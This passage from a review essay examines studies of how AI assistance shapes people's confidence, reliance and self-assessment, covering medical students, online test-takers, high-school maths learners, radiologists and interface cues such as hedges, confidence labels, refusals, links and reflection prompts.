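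In Xu and colleagues' experiment with skin photographs, medical students relied on AI more than doctors did. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, looked for automation bias in 185 second-year medical students who had not yet started their clinical placements. After a lecture on what AI can and can't do, the students ranked the possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. The new ranking was more accurate for 65 students and less accurate for 26.

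Both of these groups rated the AI as more influential than the other 94 students did. Hayden and colleagues concluded that students did not seem to reliably distinguish helpful influence from harmful, which they consider consistent with automation bias.

The ratings don't fully support that conclusion. A student who changed her ranking after consulting the chatbot was right to say that it had influenced her, whether or not the change helped. The researchers would have had to ask the 26 students how confident they were in each ranking to learn whether they knew they had been misled. Every student used the chatbot, so there was no comparison group, and some of the changes may have come from taking a second look at the case.

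The students who began with the least accurate rankings gained the most. Even a mediocre chatbot would likely produce some of this pattern, because students who start near the bottom have little room to get worse.

### When students are right to be more confident

Greater confidence is a mistake only if accuracy doesn't rise with it. Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, measured both in a randomised trial with 68 German medical students. Students spend little time on rheumatology, which deals with diseases of the joints and immune system, many of them rare and easy to confuse.

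Every student diagnosed three vignettes and rated their confidence in each main diagnosis from 0 to 10. Half worked with websites and other ordinary resources. The other half did the same, then entered the whole case into ChatGPT-4o and answered again.

| | Ordinary resources only | ChatGPT group, before using it | ChatGPT group, after using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 6.1 | 5.2 | 7.0 |
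| Confidence minus accuracy, on a scale from −1 to 1 | 0.28 | 0.06 | −0.07 |

After using ChatGPT, students ranked the right diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% in the control group. They included it in their top five in 91.2% of cases, compared with 47.1%. They also did better than ChatGPT alone, which ranked the right diagnosis first in 71.6% of cases. Their confidence rose but ended up slightly below their accuracy, while students without AI were overconfident.

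ChatGPT's contribution was probably smaller than the gap between 32% and 78% suggests, because the ChatGPT group seems to have been stronger from the start. The first two figures for that group imply that it got about 46% right before using ChatGPT. An improvement from 46% to 78% is still very large.

After using ChatGPT, the students were well calibrated on average, but Roemer and colleagues found no relationship between the students' confidence in an answer and whether it was right. In the control group, and in the ChatGPT group at first, more confident answers were more likely to be right.

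One of the three cases, a 20-year-old woman with four months of rheumatoid arthritis symptoms, shows how that could happen. Before using ChatGPT, 73.5% of the 34 students in that group diagnosed her correctly. ChatGPT usually suggested juvenile idiopathic arthritis, which by definition starts before the age of 16. Only one student had put that diagnosis first before using ChatGPT, but 13 did so afterwards, and the share who were right fell to 52.9%. Two students who were right at first asked ChatGPT about the age limit and kept their original diagnosis.

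Asking that question required only one piece of knowledge, or a suspicion that there was an age limit. Most of the French pupils never asked this kind of follow-up, although half of the medical students asked ChatGPT at least one follow-up question.

Roemer and colleagues did not retest the students without ChatGPT. The students' extra confidence was justified for diagnoses made with ChatGPT's help, but nobody knows whether their own rheumatology skills had improved or whether they believed so.

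### Estimating a score earned with AI

*Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2025) did the most to spread the idea that AI inflates people's opinion of themselves. Its experiments gave Law School Admission Test questions to US adults recruited online. Their average age was about 40 in the first experiment and 37 in the second, so they were not all students, and the results may not apply to people who are trying to learn something.

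Participants answered 20 logic questions that required no knowledge of law. Those with AI saw ChatGPT-4o beside the questions and were required to send it at least one message about each. At the end, everyone estimated how many they had got right.

In the first experiment, all 246 participants used ChatGPT, and the researchers compared them with 3,543 people who had answered the same questions without AI for an earlier study. The second experiment had 452 participants; 245 used ChatGPT and 207 did not. The researchers also promised these participants a bonus for an accurate estimate, in case people in the first experiment hadn't thought carefully about theirs.

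| | Average score out of 20 | Average estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, with ChatGPT | 13.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 |
| Second experiment, with ChatGPT | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Second experiment, without ChatGPT | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

People in the earlier study scored 9.5, so ChatGPT seems to have added about 3.5 points in the first experiment. Using a statistical model, Fernandes and colleagues estimated that the general tendency to overestimate was about twice as strong as in the earlier study. This is the basis for the claim that AI raises people's opinion of their performance more than it improves the performance itself.

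The second experiment doesn't support that claim. Scores and people's estimates of their own scores were both about 3.5 points higher with ChatGPT, so people without it overestimated themselves just as much. This comparison is better because both groups took part in the same experiment under the same instructions. People who used AI badly overestimated their scores, but the AI may not have been the reason.

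ChatGPT did not make people noticeably worse at judging individual answers. The AUC of their confidence was poor both with ChatGPT (0.62) and without it (0.61).

In their first experiment, Fernandes and colleagues also asked participants before and after the test how many questions they could solve without AI. Their answers help separate the two errors. The average estimate was 11.6 both times, so participants thought no more highly of their own ability after working through 20 questions with ChatGPT.

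The participants thought ChatGPT would have got about 17 or 18 answers right on its own, but it averaged 13.7 when the researchers ran it 100 times. Their estimates also imply that it added about five points to their scores, when it seems to have added only 3.5. So these participants gave the AI too much credit rather than taking its work for their own.

They probably also overrated themselves, since 11.6 is about two points more than people scored without AI in the earlier study, but they held that opinion of themselves before they started.

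The participants' own accounts fit this explanation. In the first experiment, 59% described relying heavily on ChatGPT, typically by pasting in the question and accepting the answer. A person who does this and believes ChatGPT is nearly always right will expect a score near 20.

In both experiments, people who claimed more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores slightly more. Participants rated their own knowledge, so this may only mean that people who rate themselves generously on one question also do so on another. Some reports instead treat the result as a sign that AI literacy backfires.

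### When the AI is taken away

Schools can test directly whether students mistake AI help for their own understanding, because students sit exams. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested this with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute mathematics lessons, a teacher reviewed a topic, then students practised on set problems and took a closed-book test on very similar ones. Both the practice and the test counted towards their grades.

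The classes differed only in what students could use during the practice period. One group had only their books and notes. A second also had a chatbot based on GPT-4 that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third had a version with safeguards. Teachers had supplied it with the correct solutions and common mistakes, and it was instructed to give hints without revealing the answer.

| | Books and notes | Ordinary chatbot | Chatbot with safeguards |
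|---|---|---|---|
| Practice score out of 100, with help | 28 | 42 | 65 |
| Test score out of 100, without help | 32 | 27 | 32 |
| How students thought they had done on the test | | No worse than the first group | Better than the first group |

The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered test scores by 17%, but the students who used it didn't think that they had done worse or learned less. The safeguarded chatbot prevented nearly all of the loss in learning. Students who used it did about as well on the test as the group without AI, but believed that they had done significantly better. Their practice scores had more than doubled, and they may have taken that as a sign of what they could do alone.

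When the researchers asked GPT-4 for the answers to these problems, it was right only 51% of the time, so the students might have done badly on the test because they had learned its mistakes. Bastani and colleagues checked this in an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by comparing problems GPT-4 usually got right with those it usually got wrong.

During the practice period, students with the ordinary chatbot scored an estimated 36 points higher than those without AI on problems that GPT-4 always got right. On problems where its reasoning was always wrong, they scored about 9 points lower. The lower scores reflect the first error, trusting a wrong answer, which was common.

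On the test, the same comparison gives losses of about 4 and 6 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance, though arithmetic errors may have done slightly more lasting harm. Students therefore seem to have done worse mainly because they had the chatbot solve the practice problems for them, whether its answers were right or wrong. The most common message they sent it was "What is the answer?" A current model would rarely get school mathematics wrong, so it would raise practice scores further, but the loss on the test might remain.

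Alp Sungu, one of the experiment's researchers, told Dolan that students tend to use ordinary chatbots as "an answer machine" (*Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, 2026). Dolan notes that the experiment covered one subject in one school, when chatbots were still new, and measured only short-term results. Students who have since had years of practice with AI might judge its effects better, or might have stopped thinking about them.

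*AI Assistance and Metacognitive Calibration*, a doctoral dissertation by Ballotti (2026), found students who were less likely to mistake AI help for their own understanding. Participants watched a statistics lecture and then worked through practice problems with immediate, delayed or no access to AI. Before taking a test without help, they predicted how well they would do.

Students with immediate access to AI predicted significantly lower scores than those who had practised without it. They were right to expect less, because practising with AI did harm test performance. Ballotti had expected the opposite, because earlier research had found that people mistake outside help for their own competence. Delayed access did not lower students' predictions in the same way, but it did not significantly improve learning either. In the *Harder Than You Think* experiments, by contrast, a delay made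 people's judgments of their own performance more accurate.

Ballotti's students and the Turkish students may have differed because they were asked different questions. Ballotti asked students to look ahead to a test without help, which might have made them think about how much the AI had done. Fernandes and colleagues also asked explicitly about performance without AI, and their participants didn't raise their opinion of themselves either. The Turkish students answered a survey at the end of the lesson that asked how the test had gone and how much they had learned. Perhaps students know that the chatbot did much of the work, but don't take this into account unless something reminds them.

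That is a guess, since the experiments also differed in the students' age, the subject and the tool. But it fits the results of *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* (Ren, 2026), in which a short prompt to reflect made undergraduates less inclined to take credit for successes and blame failures on something else.

### Does AI amplify the Dunning-Kruger effect?

In 1999 the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that people who do worst on a test overestimate themselves the most, while those who do best tend to underestimate themselves slightly. They argued that this happens because people need much the same skills to recognise a good answer as to produce one. Large studies have found the pattern repeatedly, though some researchers think it is partly a statistical artefact.

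Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, reviewed the evidence up to March 2026 and considers it too crude to say, as many do, that AI amplifies this effect by letting people who know little produce work that looks expert. If it did, the difference in overestimation between weak and strong performers would grow, but that difference shrank in the law-test experiments that are Koch's main evidence.

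The averages reported by Fernandes and colleagues don't support their stronger claim that the effect disappeared. In the first experiment, the lowest-scoring group got 10.8 questions right and overestimated by 4.5 points, while the highest-scoring group got 16 right and overestimated by 1.7. In the second, the difference between the bottom and top groups was about half as large with ChatGPT as without it, but still clear.

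The effect disappeared only in their statistical model, which gives each person a skill level *θ*. The person's expected share of right answers is Φ(*θ*), where Φ is the cumulative curve of the normal distribution, and the share she thinks she got right is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta + b}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here *b* is a bias that everyone in the group shares, and a positive *b* raises everyone's estimate. *σ* represents how vaguely people know their own skill. A *σ* above 1 pulls all estimates towards 50%, so weak performers overestimate more and strong ones may underestimate. Fernandes and colleagues count the Dunning-Kruger effect as present only if *b* is above 0 and *σ* is above 1.

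For people in the earlier study, who had no AI, *b* was 0.23 and *σ* was 1.78. For those with ChatGPT in the first experiment, *b* was 0.45 and *σ* was 1.01. These values give the following estimates for people who get 40% and 90% of the questions right.

| Actual score | Estimate without AI | Estimate with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 49% | 58% |
| 90% | 80% | 96% |

Without AI, the weaker person overestimates by 9 points and the stronger one underestimates by 10. With ChatGPT, both overestimate, by 18 and 6 points. The weaker person still overestimates more, because someone who scores 90% has little room to overestimate. Good performers, however, no longer tend to underestimate themselves. The second experiment gave a *σ* of 1.13 with ChatGPT, with a plausible range from 0.93 to 1.36, so some of the original effect could remain even by this definition.

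The scores also may not separate weak reasoners from strong ones. In the first experiment, 136 of the 246 participants scored 14, 15 or 16, and nobody scored higher. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7. Most scores therefore depended largely on what ChatGPT answered and whether the participant copied it, so someone who scored 16 wasn't necessarily better at logic than someone who scored 14. Researchers would have to measure people's reasoning without AI first to find out how AI changes the self-assessment of those who reason badly, and neither experiment did this.

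Koch proposes a different account, "metacognitive decoupling". The quality of a person's work is normally a fair guide to how much she understands, but AI can improve her work without improving her understanding. If she judges her understanding by her work, she will think it has improved too. The Turkish students with the safeguarded chatbot fit this account well. Their practice scores rose sharply and their test scores didn't change, but they thought they had done better.

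Other results fit Koch's model less well. Under the model, people's opinion of themselves should follow the quality of their work, but the law-test participants' estimates of their unaided ability stayed at 11.6, and Ballotti's students lowered theirs. Koch allows for such exceptions, saying that expertise, feedback or deliberate reflection can protect people. That is reasonable, but it makes the account hard to test unless researchers specify in advance who should be protected. Koch also acknowledges that the direct evidence comes from only a few kinds of task.

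Some of the research that Koch reviews suggests that AI could change people's confidence in themselves without improving their work. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, people's confidence in their own judgments followed the confidence that an AI expressed, and those who had worked with a very confident AI remained more confident when they no longer had its help. A student might therefore adopt a chatbot's confidence as well as its answers.

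A student who mistakes an AI-assisted score for her own ability would not necessarily trust the chatbot more. In the 249-person experiment in *Knowing About Knowing*, which Koch cites, people who overestimated their own competence tended to rely on AI too little. The student could go on to reject the advice that helped her get that score.

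## Does showing uncertainty or reasons bring trust into line with accuracy?

A chatbot can signal its confidence in an answer with a percentage, a colour or a hedge, or support the answer with a link or its reasoning. Any of these might help users trust the right answers and doubt the wrong ones. Researchers have tested all five, but they measured different outcomes. Some asked how much people trusted or liked the answers, others counted how often people accepted wrong ones, and others scored people's final decisions.

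One of these outcomes can improve while another gets worse. For example, a warning on every answer might lead people to trust the AI less and accept less of its wrong advice, but still make their decisions worse.

### A traffic light for ChatGPT's advice

The most direct test on doctors is Qazi and colleagues' second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026. Seventy-two physicians trained in using language models diagnosed six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors in the recommendations for three of the vignettes. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and a traffic light and numerical rating for each recommendation.

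The researchers set the light by prompting Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 to rate their confidence in the recommendation. They averaged the ratings in case one model was badly calibrated. GPT-5.1 is the model behind ChatGPT-5.1, so only two of the three raters were independent of the advice.

Physicians who saw the accuracy figure and the light scored 7.6 points higher than the others across all six cases (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three cases with errors, they scored about 15 points higher on those, but some of the gain could have come from physicians following the sound advice more readily.

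The trial can't show which cue worked, because physicians saw either both or neither. The accuracy figure might have made them more careful with every recommendation, or the light might have helped them spot the bad ones. Or any unusual warning might have slowed them down, whatever its colour. To find out, researchers would need groups that saw only the figure or only the light, and ideally one whose lights changed colour at random. This matters to hospitals because the accuracy figure costs almost nothing to display, while the light takes three extra model queries for every recommendation.

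### Labels that match the answers and labels that don't

*Too Sure for Our Own Good* tested a simpler display on the general public. The 184 participants attempted 20 hard logic puzzles with five options each. They answered each puzzle alone, then saw an answer from a supposed AI, labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their own answer. The researchers had scripted the AI's answers so that ten were right.

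On eight puzzles, the label showed high confidence when the answer was right and low confidence when it was wrong. Participants' accuracy on these puzzles rose by 20 points after they saw the advice. On seven others, the label was reversed, and accuracy rose by only 2 points.

The researchers call these labels calibrated and miscalibrated, but the experiment comes closer to testing discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Unlike any real model's confidence, the calibrated labels gave every right answer more confidence than every wrong one, and the miscalibrated labels did the reverse. Participants always saw a label with the advice, so the experiment can't show whether an ordinary, imperfect label is better than none.

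The 20 points and the 2 points come from different puzzles, which may have differed in difficulty, so how often people changed their minds is more informative. The paper reports this as odds, which work out as follows.

| AI's answer | Label | How often participants ended up wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | High confidence | 32% of the time when they had started out right |
| Wrong | Low confidence | 12% of the time when they had started out right |
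| Right | High confidence | 35% of the time when they had started out wrong |
| Right | Low confidence | 86% of the time when they had started out wrong |

Needless doubt about correct advice probably did even more harm than false confidence. In a pilot, people solved only about a quarter of the puzzles unaided, so most participants started out wrong and needed the correct advice that a "low" confidence label led them to reject. A model that hedged every answer would have looked cautious but left these people worse off.

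Participants also rated the advice's usefulness from 1 to 4. Advice labelled high-confidence averaged 2.48 and advice labelled low-confidence 1.87, while advice with accurate labels averaged 2.21 and advice with reversed labels 2.09. The stated confidence therefore affected ratings much more than the label's accuracy did. A company that chose its labels by user ratings would have an incentive to label all its advice high-confidence.

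### Hedges in ordinary words

Most chatbots express doubt in words, if they express it at all. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 404 people answered difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right half the time, and everyone could look things up elsewhere. In one group, half of the AI's answers contained a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". In another, half contained an impersonal hedge such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems".

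The first-person hedges lowered people's confidence in the system, made them agree with it less often and made their final answers more accurate. Accuracy seems to have improved because people accepted fewer wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects, which could have been due to chance.

The gain in accuracy is surprising because Kim and colleagues assigned the hedges to questions at random. Right answers were as likely to be hedged as wrong ones, so the hedges did not help participants decide which answers to doubt.

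General doubt can still help when the AI is often wrong and people have another source to check. Suppose a hedge sends someone to a web search that gives her the right answer 70% of the time. Searching and believing what she finds raises her accuracy by 20 points if the AI is right half the time, but lowers it by 20 points if the AI is right 90% of the time. The people solving the logic puzzles had no other source to check, which may be why doubt hurt them so much.

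Hedges should work better when they appear mainly on doubtful answers, as Steyvers and colleagues' simulation suggested, but the exact phrase matters too. *Relying on the Unreliable* measured how often people relied on answers that began with different phrases. The rate was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". It was 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's", although the two phrases seem to mean almost the same thing. The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 answers per phrase, so some of the gap between those two could be luck.

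Microsoft includes first-person hedges in its design guidance for AI products as a way to reduce overreliance. It also warns that such measures can backfire and advises developers to test them with their own users, which is sensible given how differently people responded to two phrases with nearly the same meaning.

### Marking the doubtful part of an answer

The evidence so far gives little reason to think that marking each part of a long answer separately works better than a single hedge or score.

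Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 US graduates without medical jobs eight hard medical questions, each with an answer from the outdated GPT-4o mini. Half the answers were wrong. A quarter of the participants saw plain answers, and the rest saw the same answers with one of three uncertainty displays. The first was a bar with a single uncertainty score for the whole answer. The second was a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The third used red shading to mark words to which the model had given a low probability.

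People who saw the red shading agreed with the AI more often than those who saw plain answers (73% against 67%). Perhaps the shading made unshaded words seem reliable. Some of the shading may also have marked only uncertainty about which synonym to use.

The diagram led people to check less. They opened fewer of the links in the answers and ran web searches on about 25% of the questions, compared with 34% for those who saw plain answers. They were also less confident in their own answers, as were people who saw the single score.

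None of the displays made people detectably more accurate. All four groups got between 62% and 66% of the questions right and had about the same confidence in the AI. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge the answer without looking elsewhere. If so, it saved them effort without detectably reducing their accuracy. But the searches may not have been much use anyway. One participant who reported checking carefully and feeling very confident got half of the questions right.

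The displays differed both in level of detail and in how the researchers estimated uncertainty. The scores in the bar and the diagram came from asking the model how uncertain it was, while the shading came from its word probabilities. If the shading misled people, either difference could be the cause.

Users may also need more than a signal that something is uncertain. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a tool that ranks the doubtful parts of a long answer, explains what might be wrong with each and suggests what to do about it. In a test, 18 people who could check only a limited amount used their checks more efficiently with this tool than with plain confidence cues, and found the work less demanding. The sample is tiny, but the idea suits busy doctors, who have time to check only a few things.

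### When the AI declines to answer

An uncertain model can also refuse to answer. This prevents people from accepting a wrong answer, but it annoys them. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people 18 questions each, with a mix of true and false answers. The AI refused to answer zero, two or four of the questions, depending on the group.

People were most satisfied with true answers, less with false ones and least with refusals. They preferred false answers to refusals even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones.

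Giving a reason for refusing helped a little when the AI refused only two questions. Satisfaction with the refusals rose from 1.23 to 1.91 on a scale from 1 to 5 when the AI said it had found too little information or conflicting information. When it refused four questions, the same reasons made no clear difference. People with a strong dislike of uncertainty judged the refusing systems more harshly overall.

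Nahar and colleagues found no sign that people trust a system's answers more when it sometimes refuses to answer. Participants rated its answers as no more accurate than those of a system that never refused. They were right in this experiment, because the system refused all questions equally often and half of the remaining answers were false in every group. A model that refused only when it was likely to be wrong would give better answers, and users might notice that over time, but the experiment gave participants no chance to do so.

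Participants also only rated the answers and had nothing to lose by believing a false one. A doctor might value a refusal more. Still, developers who train models on ordinary users' ratings would reward false answers over refusals, adding to the effect of benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know".

### Links and contradictions

An interface can also give people ways to check an answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people obscure factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each person saw answers from a fictional AI, half of which were wrong. The answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

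The first two columns of figures show how often participants answered correctly. The last two combine these figures for an AI that is right half the time, as in the experiment, and for one that is right 90% of the time, assuming people would treat its answers the same way.

| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | Overall, AI 50% right | Overall, AI 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
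| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| All three | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people accept more of the AI's answers, whether right or wrong, while links made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Links alone worked best when the AI was wrong half the time, but with a more accurate AI, people would do better with both links and explanations.

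Changes in trust did not match changes in accuracy. When the AI was wrong, adding links raised people's confidence in their final answer from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7, although about two-thirds of those answers were still wrong. Several participants wrote that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a link got 37% of the questions right, compared with 24% when they didn't. The links may not account for the whole difference, because careful people may click more. All the links were real and most led to accurate pages, yet people who opened one still got most of these questions wrong. Fake or irrelevant links could well have led to worse results.

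People check sources more when someone is watching. In a smaller study by Kim and colleagues, 16 participants who thought aloud as they used ChatGPT opened sources 64% of the time, compared with 26% in the online experiment. Laboratory studies with an observer may therefore make links look more useful than they are.

Three of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves. In the one about Brazil, the AI answered yes but then gave the country's population as about 213 million out of 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. People accepted 70% of the contradictory answers, compared with 83% of the wrong answers whose explanations were consistent. With only three such questions, the difference could partly reflect the questions themselves. An acceptance rate of 70% is still high for a mistake that simple arithmetic would reveal, so Kim and colleagues suggest that software could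 find and highlight such contradictions.

### Why step-by-step reasons helped radiologists

In radiology, explanations seem to have helped much more. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 US radiologists 20 published cases with scans and asked them to type in a diagnosis. One group worked without AI. The others got advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a plain answer with little or no reasoning, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning towards a single diagnosis.

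One patient was a 59-year-old woman with a painful eye that had been blind for years, a mass in the eye socket and many more in her liver. The step-by-step version linked the long blindness to a slow eye disease and correctly diagnosed melanoma that had spread from the eye. The ranked list put "metastatic carcinoma" first and did not include melanoma.

| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | How often they followed wrong advice |
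|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Ranked list | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Only the 12.2-point difference is clearly more than chance. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors notice and correct the model's errors. The last column supports this only in comparison with the ranked list, since radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with a plain answer.

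The 12.2-point gain also isn't the effect of reasons alone, because it compares AI advice that included reasons with no AI at all. Compared with the plain answer, the gain was 7.2 points. Some of that probably came from better advice, since asking GPT-4 to reason step by step made it right on one more case in 20, which could add up to 5 points. Among cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer clear. But that analysis leaves out some of the cases where the format could have mattered most, and the advantage remained in another analysis that adjusted for the advice's accuracy. So the reasons may have helped, but by less than 12.2 points. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups.

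The AI's accuracy explains much of the apparent conflict between these results and the experiments in which explanations misled people. GPT-4 was right on 80% of the radiology cases with step-by-step reasoning, while Kim and colleagues' fictional AI was right half the time. In their experiment, explanations raised participants' accuracy by 11 points when the AI was right and lowered it by almost 5 when it was wrong. With an AI that was right 80% of the time, those effects would produce a net gain of about 8 points, close to the radiologists' 7.2. The match is partly luck, since the people and tasks were so different. Explanations that help overall can still make people worse at spotting the AI's errors.

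Expertise may explain the remaining difference. Lay people accepted more wrong answers when these came with an explanation, but the radiologists, who averaged almost 14 years' experience, apparently did not. They could check each step against the scan. Wrong explanations of skin diseases also did little harm to the doctors' accuracy in Xu and colleagues' study, although those doctors got few answers right to begin with, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

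The explanation also has to contain something the reader can check. Anyone can test whether 213 million is two-thirds of 430 million, but a lay person can't so easily tell whether a mole's edge is uneven enough to matter. A radiologist can see whether the liver contains masses, but might have more trouble checking a step that relied on a blood test she knew little about.

She can't check whether the steps are the real reason for the answer. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, points out that an explanation can be persuasive without reflecting how the model reached its decision. Many of the people who thought aloud while using ChatGPT assumed that its explanations described how it had reached its answers, especially when it listed steps. It is safer to read such steps as arguments about the patient. If they hold up when checked against the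 scan, the diagnosis has some support, however the model reached it.

### The estimate behind the display

A display of uncertainty is only as reliable as the estimate behind it. When models answered patients' questions about radiology reports, they gave nearly all their answers a confidence of 8 or more out of 10. A traffic-light display based on those scores would show the same colour for almost every answer.

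The light in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* turned red when the three models' average confidence fell below ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, green only when the average was 100%, and orange in between. If that accuracy were 85%, an average confidence of 84% would give a red light and 99% an orange one. A red light therefore didn't mean that the advice was probably wrong, and an orange one could mean anything from slight doubt to near certainty.

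The seeded errors may also have made the light look better than it would be in practice. The researchers put these errors into the recommendations, so GPT-5.1 was rating statements it might never have made. A hospital needs to catch the mistakes ChatGPT actually makes, which GPT-5.1 would be more likely to agree with and other models trained on similar texts might share.

Errors are also much rarer in practice than in the trial, so a red light is less likely to mark a wrong recommendation. Suppose a light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. If half of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, 450 get a red light, and 400 of those (89%) are wrong. If only 50 of the 1,000 are wrong, 135 get a red light, and 40 of those (30%) are wrong.

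The light would still help a doctor who checked every red light, because she would find 40 of the 50 errors by checking 135 recommendations instead of 1,000. But most of her checks would find no error, and after a few weeks she might stop making them. Before showing the light to anyone, a hospital could test how often it was right on a few hundred past recommendations with known outcomes.

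## Do reflection, answering first and training reduce overconfidence?

Warning users about doubtful answers helps only if the model can identify which answers are doubtful. Teachers and software designers can instead try to change how people treat every answer, by asking them to reflect before they accept advice, withholding the advice until they have thought about the problem, or training them beforehand. These methods take time and effort, and they may lead people to reject good advice as well as bad.

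### Stopping to reflect

Ren's experiment, in which a short prompt made students less inclined to take undue credit, also measured how they responded to wrong advice. In spring 2026, 342 undergraduates at a Chinese university worked through 24 short tasks with four options each. They solved logic and probability problems, interpreted tables and graphs, and judged how believable various claims were.

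Every student first chose an answer and rated their confidence in it. A third then gave a final answer without help. The others consulted ChatGPT, running GPT-5.4, and could ask it two follow-up questions. Before finalising their answers, half of the students who used ChatGPT also had to write what their own reason had been before they relied on the AI, which part of its explanation rested on evidence rather than fluency, and what would make them reject its recommendation.

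| | No AI | ChatGPT | ChatGPT and reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted | | 62.4% | 39.7% |
| Final accuracy | 65.8% | 72.4% | 75.1% |
| Final confidence, from 0 to 100 | 68.4 | 76.1 | 72.3 |
| Average time per task | | 86 seconds | 105 seconds |

Students who reflected accepted wrong advice far less often. They judged more accurately how much ChatGPT had influenced them, while the other ChatGPT users tended to underestimate it. But no group was very overconfident in its final answers. If we read the confidence ratings as percentages, students with ChatGPT alone overestimated their accuracy by about 4 points, and those who reflected underestimated theirs by about 3.

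Accuracy was only 2.7 points higher with reflection, a difference that could be due to chance. ChatGPT was wrong on a third of the tasks, so reflection led students to reject seven or eight more wrong recommendations per 100 tasks, but they gave fewer than three more right answers. They must have replaced some wrong recommendations with other wrong answers, or rejected more of the right advice.

Ren writes that both groups usually followed right advice, but shows this only in a chart, without numbers. The minimum share they followed can be worked out from the other figures. In the group without reflection, students rejected wrong advice on about 13 of every 100 tasks, so at most about 13 of their 72 right answers came from doing so. The other 59 or more must have come from following right advice, which means that they followed at least 90% of it. The same calculation gives at least 82% for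 students who reflected. These minimums don't show whether both groups followed nearly all of the right advice or reflection led students to reject a fair amount of it.

Ren's figures for how often final answers matched ChatGPT's also conflict with the minimums. The paper reports 59% without reflection and 47% with it, but the minimums imply at least 81% and 68%. Either one of the figures is wrong or Ren calculated it differently from the description in the paper.

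The missing numbers matter more when the AI is more accurate. If ChatGPT had been right 90% of the time, the same drop in the acceptance of wrong advice would have prevented at most 2.3 errors per 100 tasks. Rejecting an extra 2.5% of the right advice would have cancelled out this benefit.

Reflection added about 18 seconds per task, or about four minutes for each wrong recommendation it stopped students from accepting. That extra time is worthwhile if the recommendation is a drug dose, but not if it is a quiz answer.

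Some features of the experiment may have made reflection look better than it would in ordinary use. Students learned after each task whether they had been right, so they could see that ChatGPT was often wrong. Its error rate of one in three is surprisingly high for a 2026 model on short multiple-choice questions. Ren also had no comparison group that simply waited 18 seconds, so the extra time might have helped as much as the questions did. Ren, the only author, recruited from a single university and tested only immediate decisions. Someone else needs to repeat the experiment, ideally with longer tasks, and report in full how often students accept correct advice.

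### Making people think before they see the answer

Every student in Ren's experiment answered before consulting ChatGPT, but those who didn't reflect still accepted most of its wrong advice. Answering first is a form of cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes users think before they see or accept AI advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to safety-critical fields such as medicine and aviation.

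The best-known test is in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). Its 199 participants, recruited online in the US, looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with a similar-tasting one that had less. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but on a quarter of the meals it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate.

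The researchers tried three kinds of forcing. In one, participants chose an answer, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their minds. In another, they waited 30 seconds while reading a message that the AI was processing the image. In the third, they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button. Other participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, or had no AI. The three kinds of forcing had similar effects, so the table combines them.

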